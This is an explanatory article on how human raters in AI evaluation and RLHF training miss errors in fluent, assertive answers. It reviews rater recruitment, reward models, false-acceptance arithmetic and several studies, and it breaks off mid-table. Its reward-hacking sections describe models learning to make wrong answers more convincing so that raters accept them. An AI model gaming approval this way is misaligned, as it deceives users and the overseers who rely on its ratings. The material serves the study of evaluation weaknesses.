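# How non-expert raters are misled by fluent, confident but wrong AI answers

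## How ratings are collected and why a wrong answer can pass

In human evaluation, people judge the answers a language model has written. Developers use these judgements to find out how good a model is and, in many cases, to train the next version. The method suits tasks such as writing poems or party invitations, where the developer mostly wants what people like. It is less reliable for questions that have a right answer, because the rater often doesn't know that answer and has little chance to look it up. A wrong answer written in clear, detailed and confident prose can therefore get the same rating as a right one.

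### Who rates, and what they are asked

A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") is anyone who judges AI answers. Some raters are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited raters on one such platform, Prolific. They required native English and a perfect record on earlier tasks, but no knowledge of any particular subject. Other raters are contractors whom an AI company hires through an outsourcing firm. Ordinary users also rate answers when they press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two answers from a chatbot. Some raters are domain experts, who have training or work experience in the subject of the answer.

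Paid work of this kind has grown. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or at least about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who train AI for a living include laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Not all of them rate answers, but the typical paid rater of 2026 is probably better educated than the crowd worker of a few years ago.

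But education in one field helps little with questions from another. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rated answers from Google's Gemini model. The contractors had been allowed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Google reportedly told them to stop skipping these prompts, rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly change its algorithms.

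Some projects screen their raters more strictly. *PLLuM*, a 2025 paper on a family of Polish language models, describes its screening in unusual detail. The team received 70 applications and chose people based on their agreement with reference ratings, the clarity of their reasons and their awareness of the subject. The recruits then rated and ranked 100 samples that already had expert labels, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the actual rating work.

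The question raters are given also matters. The simplest is whether an answer is correct, which they can answer with yes, no or a degree of confidence. Another common format is a score from 1 to 5. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models on people's judgements, gives a sample scale on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Such a score combines correctness, clarity and helpfulness in one number, and the separate judgements can't be recovered from it.

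To collect ratings for training, developers usually ask raters to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie, but an early one at the AI company Anthropic had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a preference label, a single bit that records which answer won. Lambert points out that the winner need not be correct, because the rater may have picked the better of two wrong answers.

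Whether that is a mistake depends on what the rater was supposed to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates raters who supply evidence about some fact from raters who have a say because they represent the public. Only those supplying evidence need credentials of some kind, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. A rater who is asked which of two answers they prefer, and picks the better written of two wrong ones, has done what they were asked to do. The mistake happens when a developer treats that choice as evidence about which answer is true.

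### From ratings to training

The simpler use of ratings is as a test score. A developer shows raters answers from an old model and a new one, then compares the approval rates, meaning the share of each model's answers that raters accept as correct. If raters are easy to fool, the developer may release the wrong model, but the ratings don't change either model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings to change the model. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has it produce several answers to each of many prompts. Raters compare the answers. When several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, on the preference labels. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until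 the answers raters preferred tend to get higher numbers.

In the standard formulation, the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the scores only to the extent that it affected the raters' choices.

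In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because otherwise training can produce nonsense that scores well. They use a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent.

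At those prices, AI judges have taken over much of the rating. For mathematics and code, developers can also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. RLHF is now one of several training stages, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People now rate largely the questions that have no automatic check, and raters have no quick way to check many of these either.

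Preference datasets also leave out much about how each rating was made. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they typically hold the prompt, the candidate answers and the label. If nobody recorded how long the rater took, whether they looked anything up or whether they knew the subject, the developer has to give a careful verdict and a guess the same weight.

### Correctness, approval and imitation

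Three quantities are easy to confuse. The developer wants true correctness, which researchers measure with a gold label, a verdict they treat as true because it comes from tests, an answer key or careful checking. Human approval is the judgment raters give under working conditions. The reward model's score is an automatic imitation of human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write the three as $R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$.

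Training optimizes a model only against the reward model, which imitates human raters. Raising the reward model's score without getting better at the intended task is reward hacking, and it can happen in two ways. The reward model may imitate people poorly and give high marks to a quirk that no rater would accept, such as a string of rare words. Anyone who reads the output will notice this. If the reward model instead accurately imitates people, including their mistakes, an answer that exploits those mistakes gets a high score and also gets past the raters, so a second look by similar raters won't reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues consider this second case more harmful for that reason. They also consider it harder for a model to reach, because in training the model receives only the reward model's scores, not the judgments of the people who will evaluate it later.

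Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Approval may track correctness fairly well among the answers a model gives before training, but it may not do so among answers that training has selected for approval.

### Counting the wrong answers that pass

The false-acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Calculating it requires gold labels. The approval rate cannot show how often wrong answers pass, because it combines ratings of right and wrong answers.

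Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 answers, and raters accept 40 of the 50 right ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. Approval is 60%, because raters accepted 60 of the 100 answers. False acceptance is 40%, because they accepted 20 of the 50 wrong answers. Rater error is 30%, because they rejected 10 right answers and accepted 20 wrong ones. The developer then trains the model on approval. The model gets no better at the questions, but its wrong answers become more convincing, and raters accept 32 of the 50.

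| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72% |
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 64% |
| Rater error | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 33% | 44% |

Measured by approval alone, this is a gain of twelve points, but someone who relies on accepted answers is worse off, because 32 of the 72 are now wrong, compared with 20 of the 60 before.

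The arithmetic generalises. If c is the share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers that raters accept and f the false-acceptance rate, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Approval therefore rises when the model is right more often, when raters recognise right answers more often, or when wrong answers become more persuasive. In the example, a real improvement to 80% accuracy would also produce 72% approval if raters approved 80% of right answers and still approved 40% of wrong ones. A developer who has only the approval rate cannot tell a model that is right on 80 questions in 100 from one that is right on 50.

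Having more raters judge each answer helps only up to a point, and it can make the result worse. Suppose three raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides. If each rater accepts 40% of wrong answers, the majority accepts about 35%, a small improvement. If each accepts 64%, the majority accepts about 70%, which is worse than using a single rater. Real raters' errors are also not independent, because they all read the same confident sentence. Developers often take high agreement among raters as a sign of good data, but raters can also agree because they all made the same mistake.

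### Why appearance is cheap to judge and facts are costly

An answer's surface features are the properties a rater can see without checking the content, such as its length, tone, formatting and number of cited sources. One of them is assertiveness, meaning how confidently the answer is worded, whether or not it is correct. Hosking and colleagues start from the observation that raters look for shortcuts, and so are more likely to judge by fluency than by factual accuracy, which takes more effort to check.

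In one task from Google's training documents, the people who rated Bard, its chatbot in 2023, had to judge how helpful and accurate Bard's dosage recommendations for the blood pressure drug Lisinopril were. A rater without medical training can see whether such an answer is tidy and sounds like a doctor, but to know whether the dose is right, they have to find a reliable reference and work out which patients it covers. A longer answer makes the problem worse because each extra claim needs its own check, and at a glance the added length looks like thoroughness.

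Judging an answer by its style makes some sense when a person wrote it, because someone who writes fluently and in detail about a drug has usually learned something about it. A language model can write that way just as easily when the content is wrong, so its style is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

How far a rater can get beyond appearance depends on four conditions, and studies of misled raters differ in all of them.

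Knowledge is the most obvious. A rater who knows the subject may spot an error while reading, with no separate checking at all.

Other raters are limited by time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation, reported that the Bard raters sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 1 minute 40 seconds to read a single 400-word answer, leaving about 1 minute 20 seconds to check it.

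Access to sources means what the rater may consult, such as a reference text, a search engine or a way to run code. Google told its Bard raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and said they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". Wen and colleagues, by contrast, let the raters who judged computer programs write their own test cases and run the code.

The last condition is incentive. Flat pay per task rewards speed, while a bonus for correct verdicts rewards checking. Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. But such a bonus requires a gold label for every item, and a company that had those labels would have little need for raters to judge correctness. In everyday rating work, the company can more easily test for attention, for instance by slipping in an answer that belongs to a different question,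 as Hosking and colleagues did. This catches raters who click without reading, but not those who read every word and believe a confident mistake. Ordinary users aren't paid, and though they may care a great deal whether the answer is right, they often rate it before they have had a chance to find out.

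## Long answers judged by experts in seven fields and by crowd workers

Long-form question answering means writing a paragraph or more in reply to an open question, such as why people go bald on top and not at the sides. Researchers often take the questions from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the replies. The topics range from copyright law to nuclear weapons, so no rater knows all of them. An answer may also contain half a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, and the rater has to give the whole answer a single verdict.

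### Two minutes for two answers

For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, to compare answers from a system the researchers had built. Each volunteer saw a question with two answers in random order and chose which answered it better, which was more coherent and which was more factually correct. Volunteers could declare a tie and use a search engine, preferably only for Wikipedia. Because some had little time, the researchers told them to prioritize the overall choice, which made judging correctness optional.

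In interviews afterwards, volunteers said they often didn't know the topics and so struggled to tell whether an answer was correct. They thought domain experts would do better. They reported spending about two minutes on each pair. The system's answers averaged 187 words, so reading two of them at 240 words a minute takes more than a minute and a half, which leaves less than 30 seconds for checking.

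The volunteers could still tell some answers apart. In one test they preferred the human-written answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. They said both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject. Models have since largely stopped drifting, so non-experts have lost a useful warning sign.

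In another test, Krishna and colleagues fed their system random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of relevant ones. Volunteers preferred the answers based on relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and those based on random paragraphs 33% of the time. The volunteers may well have been right to show only a slight preference, rather than failing to spot ungrounded answers. Both sets of answers shared about as many words with the relevant paragraphs, which suggests that the system was ignoring its sources either way. The evidence that these raters struggled to judge correctness is therefore their own testimony, since nobody counted how many wrong answers they accepted.

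### Raters who check an answer against its sources

Later that year, OpenAI tried to make the rater's job easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. Raters saw the quotations next to the answer. The researchers reasoned that judging whether an arbitrary claim is true is very hard, and that judging whether a given source supports it is much easier.

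They hired 56 contractors, five of whom produced about half of the data. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, though not necessarily in the subject of the question. Each passed a paid trial of a few hours and then earned an hourly wage, so rushing didn't earn them more. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. Later researchers call these people crowd workers, but they were more carefully selected and worked more slowly than the term suggests.

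Raters read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. They then did the same for the second answer, compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and gave an overall preference. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to weigh unsupported information most heavily and irrelevant information least, except in extreme cases. For most of the project, however, raters could skip everything but the overall preference in nine tasks out of ten. The reward model learned only from that preference.

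A claim counted as "supported" if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. This check can catch real mistakes. One rater objected to an answer that called pi bonds the weakest chemical bonds, because its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds. A reader can see that mismatch without a chemistry degree.

But the check depends on the quality of the sources. WebGPT sometimes quotes unreliable pages, and the researchers give the example of an answer claiming that people can make their wishes come true just by thinking. They warned that their training rewards a model for choosing references raters will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They did not directly measure how often WebGPT invented plausible details on the ELI5 questions, because raters had trouble spotting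 the subtle cases.

Two raters given the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other had a preference. Picking between the two answers at random would give 50% agreement.

### What the experts preferred

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, gave a similar task to people who knew the subject. They recruited experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history on Upwork, a site for freelancers. Candidates needed at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it, such as teaching. Of the 35 who took a paid trial, 13 met the standard and wanted to continue: three each in biology and history, two each in physics and economics, and one in each of the other three fields.

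Each field had 20 questions, which Reddit users had asked in the second half of 2021. The experts compared a highly upvoted human answer with one from GPT-3 in 75 pairs, and two human answers with different numbers of upvotes in 65 pairs. They chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes, and they earned $3.25 for it. The researchers collected 260 judgements.

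Experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 61.8% of the time. That figure is an average of the seven fields' percentages, so law, with 10 judgements from a single expert, counts as much as history, with 45 judgements from three. Counting each judgement once, experts chose GPT-3 in 78 of 145 cases, or 54%. Economists and the legal expert chose GPT-3 90% of the time, while historians chose it only 24% of the time. The history questions were the longest and most complex, and the human answers to them were much longer than GPT-3's.

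Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Among experts, it was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. If experts pick each side about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the economics value means that two economists chose different answers in roughly three cases out of ten. Chemistry, law and technology have no figure because they had only one expert each.

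Many of these disagreements were about what makes an answer good. In response to a question about how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once, one answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected that answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, while the other preferred it because the comparison made the idea easier to grasp. Both could judge the physics, but they disagreed about whether a technical flaw in an analogy matters in an explanation for beginners.

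### The reasons each group gave

Xu and colleagues compared experts with non-experts using 50 written justifications from their own experts and 50 from the WebGPT raters, each explaining a choice between a human answer and a model answer. They coded each justification for nine properties of the answers and noted which properties had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the WebGPT raters 20 times. Experts gave completeness (whether the answer covers everything the question asks) as a deciding reason 12 times, and the WebGPT raters did so 6 times. The WebGPT raters were far more likely to base their decision on surface features such as conciseness and specific detail. But in both groups, the most common deciding reason was that the answer was easy to understand.

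On one biology question, the expert spotted an error in the human answer. A Reddit user had asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how it does so and whether location matters. Another user replied that it "kind of" does, and mentioned having a clotting disorder and taking blood thinners to make clots dissolve faster. GPT-3 answered that the body does not absorb all clots and that location can affect how quickly they break down. The expert objected to the human answer because blood thinners cannot break down clots. They keep clots from forming or growing while the body dissolves them.

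A non-expert could easily have trusted the human answer, since someone who takes the drug seems likely to know what it does. The answer came with no references, so checking for support would not have directly exposed the mistake. The expert caught it, but the expert's published comment does not mention an error in GPT-3's answer. GPT-3 credited the breakdown of clots to "the body's natural clotting mechanism", although clotting builds clots and a separate process, fibrinolysis, dissolves them.

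An expert who values completeness can also reward a weak claim. On the baldness question, GPT-3 gave two reasons: the follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to a hormone, and the hair at the sides gets less sun. The expert preferred this answer to a human one because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, so the claim about the sun helped it win. Yet the same expert wrote that 95% of cases come from an inherited condition, which neither answer had mentioned, and doctors do not count sunlight among the established causes of that condition.

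### How far the comparison can be trusted

The gap between 36 and 20 suggests that experts pay more attention to facts, but the two groups judged different questions and different models. The experts also saw GPT-3's answers without references, while the WebGPT raters saw answers with quotations attached.

The experts also wrote longer justifications than the WebGPT raters, averaging 174 words against 46. Part of the gap may come from the forms they filled in. Xu and colleagues asked the experts to quote any factual error, explain it and link to a reference if they could. They also asked about missing parts, irrelevant material and ease of reading. The WebGPT raters' comments were optional, and some of those raters had already marked unsupported claims in an earlier step and may have seen no need to repeat themselves.

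A mention of factuality also doesn't show that the rater was right. An expert who writes that an answer is accurate adds one to the count for factuality even if the answer contains a mistake. The study had no gold labels, so nobody can calculate a false-acceptance rate for either group.

Besides knowing more, the experts had other advantages that help a rater see past an answer's appearance. They took 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the WebGPT raters took about ten. They could look for their own references, while the WebGPT raters worked mainly from passages the model had chosen. The experts were paid per question, which gave them a reason to hurry, while the WebGPT raters were paid per hour. Any of these differences, except perhaps pay, could explain why the experts focused more on facts.

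In their comments, the WebGPT raters praised short, direct answers, and one complained that an answer about economics was "overly detailed". By contrast, longer answers tend to win on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots and votes on their answers. The WebGPT raters' preference probably came partly from their instructions, since Nakano and colleagues had told them to mark irrelevant information and count it against an answer.

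The raters' choices show a much weaker preference for short answers. Xu and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the WebGPT raters' overall preference in 52% of pairs of human and model answers and in 57% of pairs of model answers, so length hardly mattered, and longer answers won slightly more often. The shorter answer usually won only on coherence, in 62% of the human–model pairs. The same rule matched the experts' overall preference 68% of the time. Experts may choose longer answers because these cover more of the question, but the result means that preferring longer answers is not a sign that a rater lacks knowledge.

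The WebGPT raters also liked detail when it seemed informative. One compared a human's answer and the model's answer about why the solar system is flat. The human's answer gave the correct reason, the conservation of angular momentum, in a few sentences. The model's answer added that Pluto's orbit is tilted because of its "low gravity and isolated orbit", but astronomers usually attribute the tilt to Neptune's gravity. The rater called the human's answer too brief and the model's answer "very useful, interesting, and detailed".

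Xu and colleagues trained two models on the WebGPT preference labels, much as a developer trains a reward model, and compared their predictions with the experts' choices. The labels came from thousands of careful comparisons that took about ten minutes each. The models matched the experts 67% and 69% of the time, about as often as always picking the longer answer did (68%). Two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

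### Errors marked phrase by phrase

Because an overall preference does not show where an answer went wrong, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked experts to highlight and explain each error. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, covers 698 ELI5 questions in the same seven fields. Each question has a highly upvoted human answer and an answer from GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to write at about the same length as the human answer so that length alone could not decide the preference. For each field, they recruited three people with an undergraduate or graduate degree in the subject through Prolific, a platform for research participants.

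The experts marked about 1,800 errors in five categories: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful references or examples. Some were hard to see, and about 42% of the factual errors were shorter than a sentence. In an otherwise plausible explanation of why some countries cannot build nuclear weapons, for instance, an expert marked the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element and cited the World Nuclear Association to refute it.

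Experts preferred GPT-4's answers 80.7% of the time. Even in history, where experts in the earlier study had mostly rejected GPT-3's answers, they chose GPT-4's in 91% of cases. One reason is that GPT-4 is a newer model, and another is that the history questions came from ELI5, whereas the earlier study also used AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for more demanding questions.

| Field | Preferred GPT-3's answer (Xu and colleagues) | Agreement (kappa) | Preferred GPT-4's answer (Sachdeva and colleagues) | Agreement (alpha) |
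|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 53.3% | 0.52 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Physics | 65% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 50% | one expert | 78% | 0.20 |
| Economics | 90% | 0.40 | 86% | 0.31 |
| Law | 90% | one expert | 84% | 0.59 |
| Technology | 60% | one expert | 84% | 0.53 |
| History | 24.4% | 0.65 | 91% | 0.52 |
| Average of fields | 61.8% | – | 80.7% | 0.36 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last column, works much like kappa, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. The researchers calculated it on about 15% of the questions, or roughly 15 per field, so each field's value is uncertain. Still, the physicists agreed no more often than chance would predict.

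Sachdeva and colleagues scored each answer for each category of error. For facts, relevance and completeness, the score is one minus the share of sentences that contain an error of that kind. Human and GPT-4 answers both scored high on facts and relevance, and low on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, and people tended to digress. GPT-4 had the higher overall score in every field, but that score cannot explain the experts' preferences because it includes a point for being the preferred answer. The category scores are averages over many answers, so they cannot show whether an expert rejected a particular answer because of a particular error.

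Later in the study, the researchers trained a model to point out sentences with missing information and had another model rewrite the answers accordingly. Three annotators then compared 50 original answers from each of three datasets with their rewrites. For HaluQuestQA, they found every rewrite more complete and preferred 92% of them overall. For ELI5, they found 62% of the rewrites more complete and the rest equally complete, yet they preferred all of them. They must have preferred the other 38% for some reason besides completeness. The rewriting model also changed the wording, so those rewrites may have read more smoothly, or they may have been more accurate.

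### Expert evaluations of newer models

By 2026, researchers had reported expert evaluations of newer systems, but these evaluations give much more evidence about how experts disagree with each other than about how they differ from other raters.

Disagreement persists even after training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), mental health experts attended a 90-minute session to agree on a rating scale and then scored AI responses independently. When rating how well the responses kept to proper boundaries, one expert scored 92% of them 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. The strict expert had understood the scale but held a firm view about what an AI must tell users about its limits. One of the experts said that no objective test, like a blood test, exists for a good response.

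Judging completeness is difficult even when experts work claim by claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a single AI product, experts decided whether answers to medical questions stated, omitted or contradicted a given claim. Kappa between two experts was 0.48, lower than the 0.59 and 0.55 that two AI judges reached with the experts. Agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, where the experts had only 16 claims to judge. They disagreed mostly about whether an answer had stated or omitted a claim.

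With small samples, such disagreement can hide the difference a study is meant to detect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compares two versions of an AI system on a lung cancer research task. The two experts' quality ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the average ratings of the two versions differed by 0.39. Non-experts also rated the outputs, and their agreement on quality was close to zero. The study is too small to show whether experts judged better than non-experts.

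Some researchers now match raters to questions more closely than by general field. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), four computer science experts sorted questions in their field as within, near or outside their own expertise, then judged AI research reports on questions that suited them. The aim was to reduce judgements based on surface features. By that standard, a biology degree might not qualify someone to judge every biology question on ELI5.

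Ordinary users still miss errors, as earlier studies would suggest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. In two cases, a user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. These conversations illustrate the value of subject knowledge but are too few to measure it.

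The raters with the most expertise in any of these evaluations were scientists who judged answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, first worked with three scientists who had 15 to 40 years of research experience. Together they sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, such as invented technical terms and fabricated citations. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. Both the scientist and a developer of language models noticed that important information was missing, but only the scientist saw that the answer gave the tests in the wrong order.

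The researchers then watched ten other scientists judge answers about their own papers. Without help, the scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete statements but tended to overlook subtle made-up details and citation errors. The list of 20 patterns appeared to help them find some of these.

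## Confident wording and planted errors in controlled experiments

Raters often prefer the more fluent of two answers, but that answer may also be more accurate, because stronger models tend to be better at both. To separate the effects of fluency and accuracy, researchers control the answers. Some have a model answer the same prompt in different tones, and others add false statements to a good answer to see whether raters object. Either way, the researchers have a fair idea of which answers are wrong, so they can estimate how many errors raters miss.

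### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues first examined what a single overall score reflects. They took prompts from three collections: news articles to summarise, product specifications to turn into a sales description, and how-to questions from the website wikiHow. They collected responses from four language models and added the human-written text that came with each prompt, for a total of 900 outputs.

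One group of crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten faults as present or absent: harmful content, bad grammar, claiming abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, self-contradiction, and inconsistency (misrepresenting material in the prompt). The researchers kept the groups separate because looking for faults changes how people score. When the second group also gave overall scores, those scores followed the marked faults more closely.

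The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how many points each fault costs:

predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the score of an output with no faults, e₁ is 1 if workers marked the first fault and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the number of points that fault takes off. The researchers used a variant called Lasso, which sets a weight to zero unless the fault clearly helps predict the score. Six of the ten faults kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

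Raters may have good reason to mind a refusal more than a factual error, because an answer with one wrong detail can still be useful, while a refusal leaves the user with nothing. But refusals are also much easier to spot. Agreement among workers, measured by Gwet's AC1 (a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa), was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The regression also counted only the factual errors that workers had noticed.

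Workers checking for faults had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for every fault on the list.

First impressions seem to have influenced the workers too. Some outputs were decoys, written in response to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly decide whether a response is good or bad and then find faults that fit that judgment.

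### The same prompts in a cautious and an authoritative tone

If a bad impression makes raters see errors that aren't there, a good one might make them miss real errors. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden style instructions. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it were very knowledgeable. The other two asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language. Five models produced 1,500 outputs in these four styles and with no style instruction, and raters saw only the outputs.

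One group of crowd workers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and how complex each output was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

A hidden instruction might also change how often a model is wrong. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and treated their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth. For each style, they subtracted their own error rate from the crowd's. A gap of zero would mean that crowd workers reported as many errors as the authors did, and a large negative gap means that they missed many. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out outputs that refused to answer:

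| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | −19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | −14.3 |

Crowd workers thought the authoritative answers were the most reliable and the cautious ones were the least reliable, but the authors found twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones.

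The gap could be wider for authoritative answers simply because they contained more errors to miss, so proportions are more useful here. The crowd marked errors at 57% of the authors' rate in cautious answers, 21% in answers with no style instruction and 9% in authoritative answers. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the false-acceptance rate was at least 43% for cautious answers, 79% with no instruction and 91% for authoritative ones.

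Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern, with gaps of −6.0 points for cautious answers, −10.3 for answers with no instruction and −16.7 for authoritative ones. Raters only had to compare the output with the prompt on the same screen to find these errors. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the main reason they missed them, and an assertive tone probably also makes people read less carefully.

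The authors' error rates come from small samples, and their percentages fit counts of 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious style and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative style, a difference that chance could produce. The crowd's percentages seem to cover all the outputs in each style, about 300, so subtracting one rate from the other compares averages over different sets of answers. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowd's bias did not depend on the instructions. When the researchers sorted all the outputs by how assertive they sounded, regardless of instruction, workers still marked fewer errors in the more assertive ones.

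Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations "expert," in quotation marks. They had no special training in sloe gin or the other subjects of the prompts. They took more care than the crowd, so the gap between their ratings and the crowd's indicates how much difference care makes, but little about the effect of subject knowledge. They had also designed the experiment and expected assertiveness to matter, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

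Across the outputs, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Raters may give higher scores because an answer sounds sure of itself, or they may see an answer as more assertive because it is good. A model that handles a prompt well may also produce both better content and firmer wording. These explanations are harder to separate because workers rated how assertive and persuasive each response was on a scale labelled "Persuasiveness". Good answers tend to be persuasive, so some of the correlation between assertiveness and quality comes from the wording of the question.

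The outputs written under hidden instructions are better evidence about cause, because the researchers set their tone. Cautious outputs got the lowest quality scores, and authoritative ones scored slightly above the baseline. This suggests that tone affects ratings, but raters could also have fairly marked down the cautious outputs for containing less.

### Errors planted on purpose

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, changed the content of the answers instead. They chose 40 general questions that they thought the public could easily understand, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote six versions of each answer. One was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had several minor errors and one had several major errors. The other two were factually correct but had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of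 English or the grammar mistakes of an intermediate one. GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and at about 50, making twelve answers per question. The researchers checked them all by hand and edited those that lacked the intended mistakes.

Raters saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each pair was shown in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The crowd workers were 377 people in the United States with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Another 20 "expert" annotators, who held at least a master's degree in any subject from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. As in Hosking's study, the experts were careful general readers, not domain experts.

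Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each version starts at 1000, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. If two versions have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
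|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
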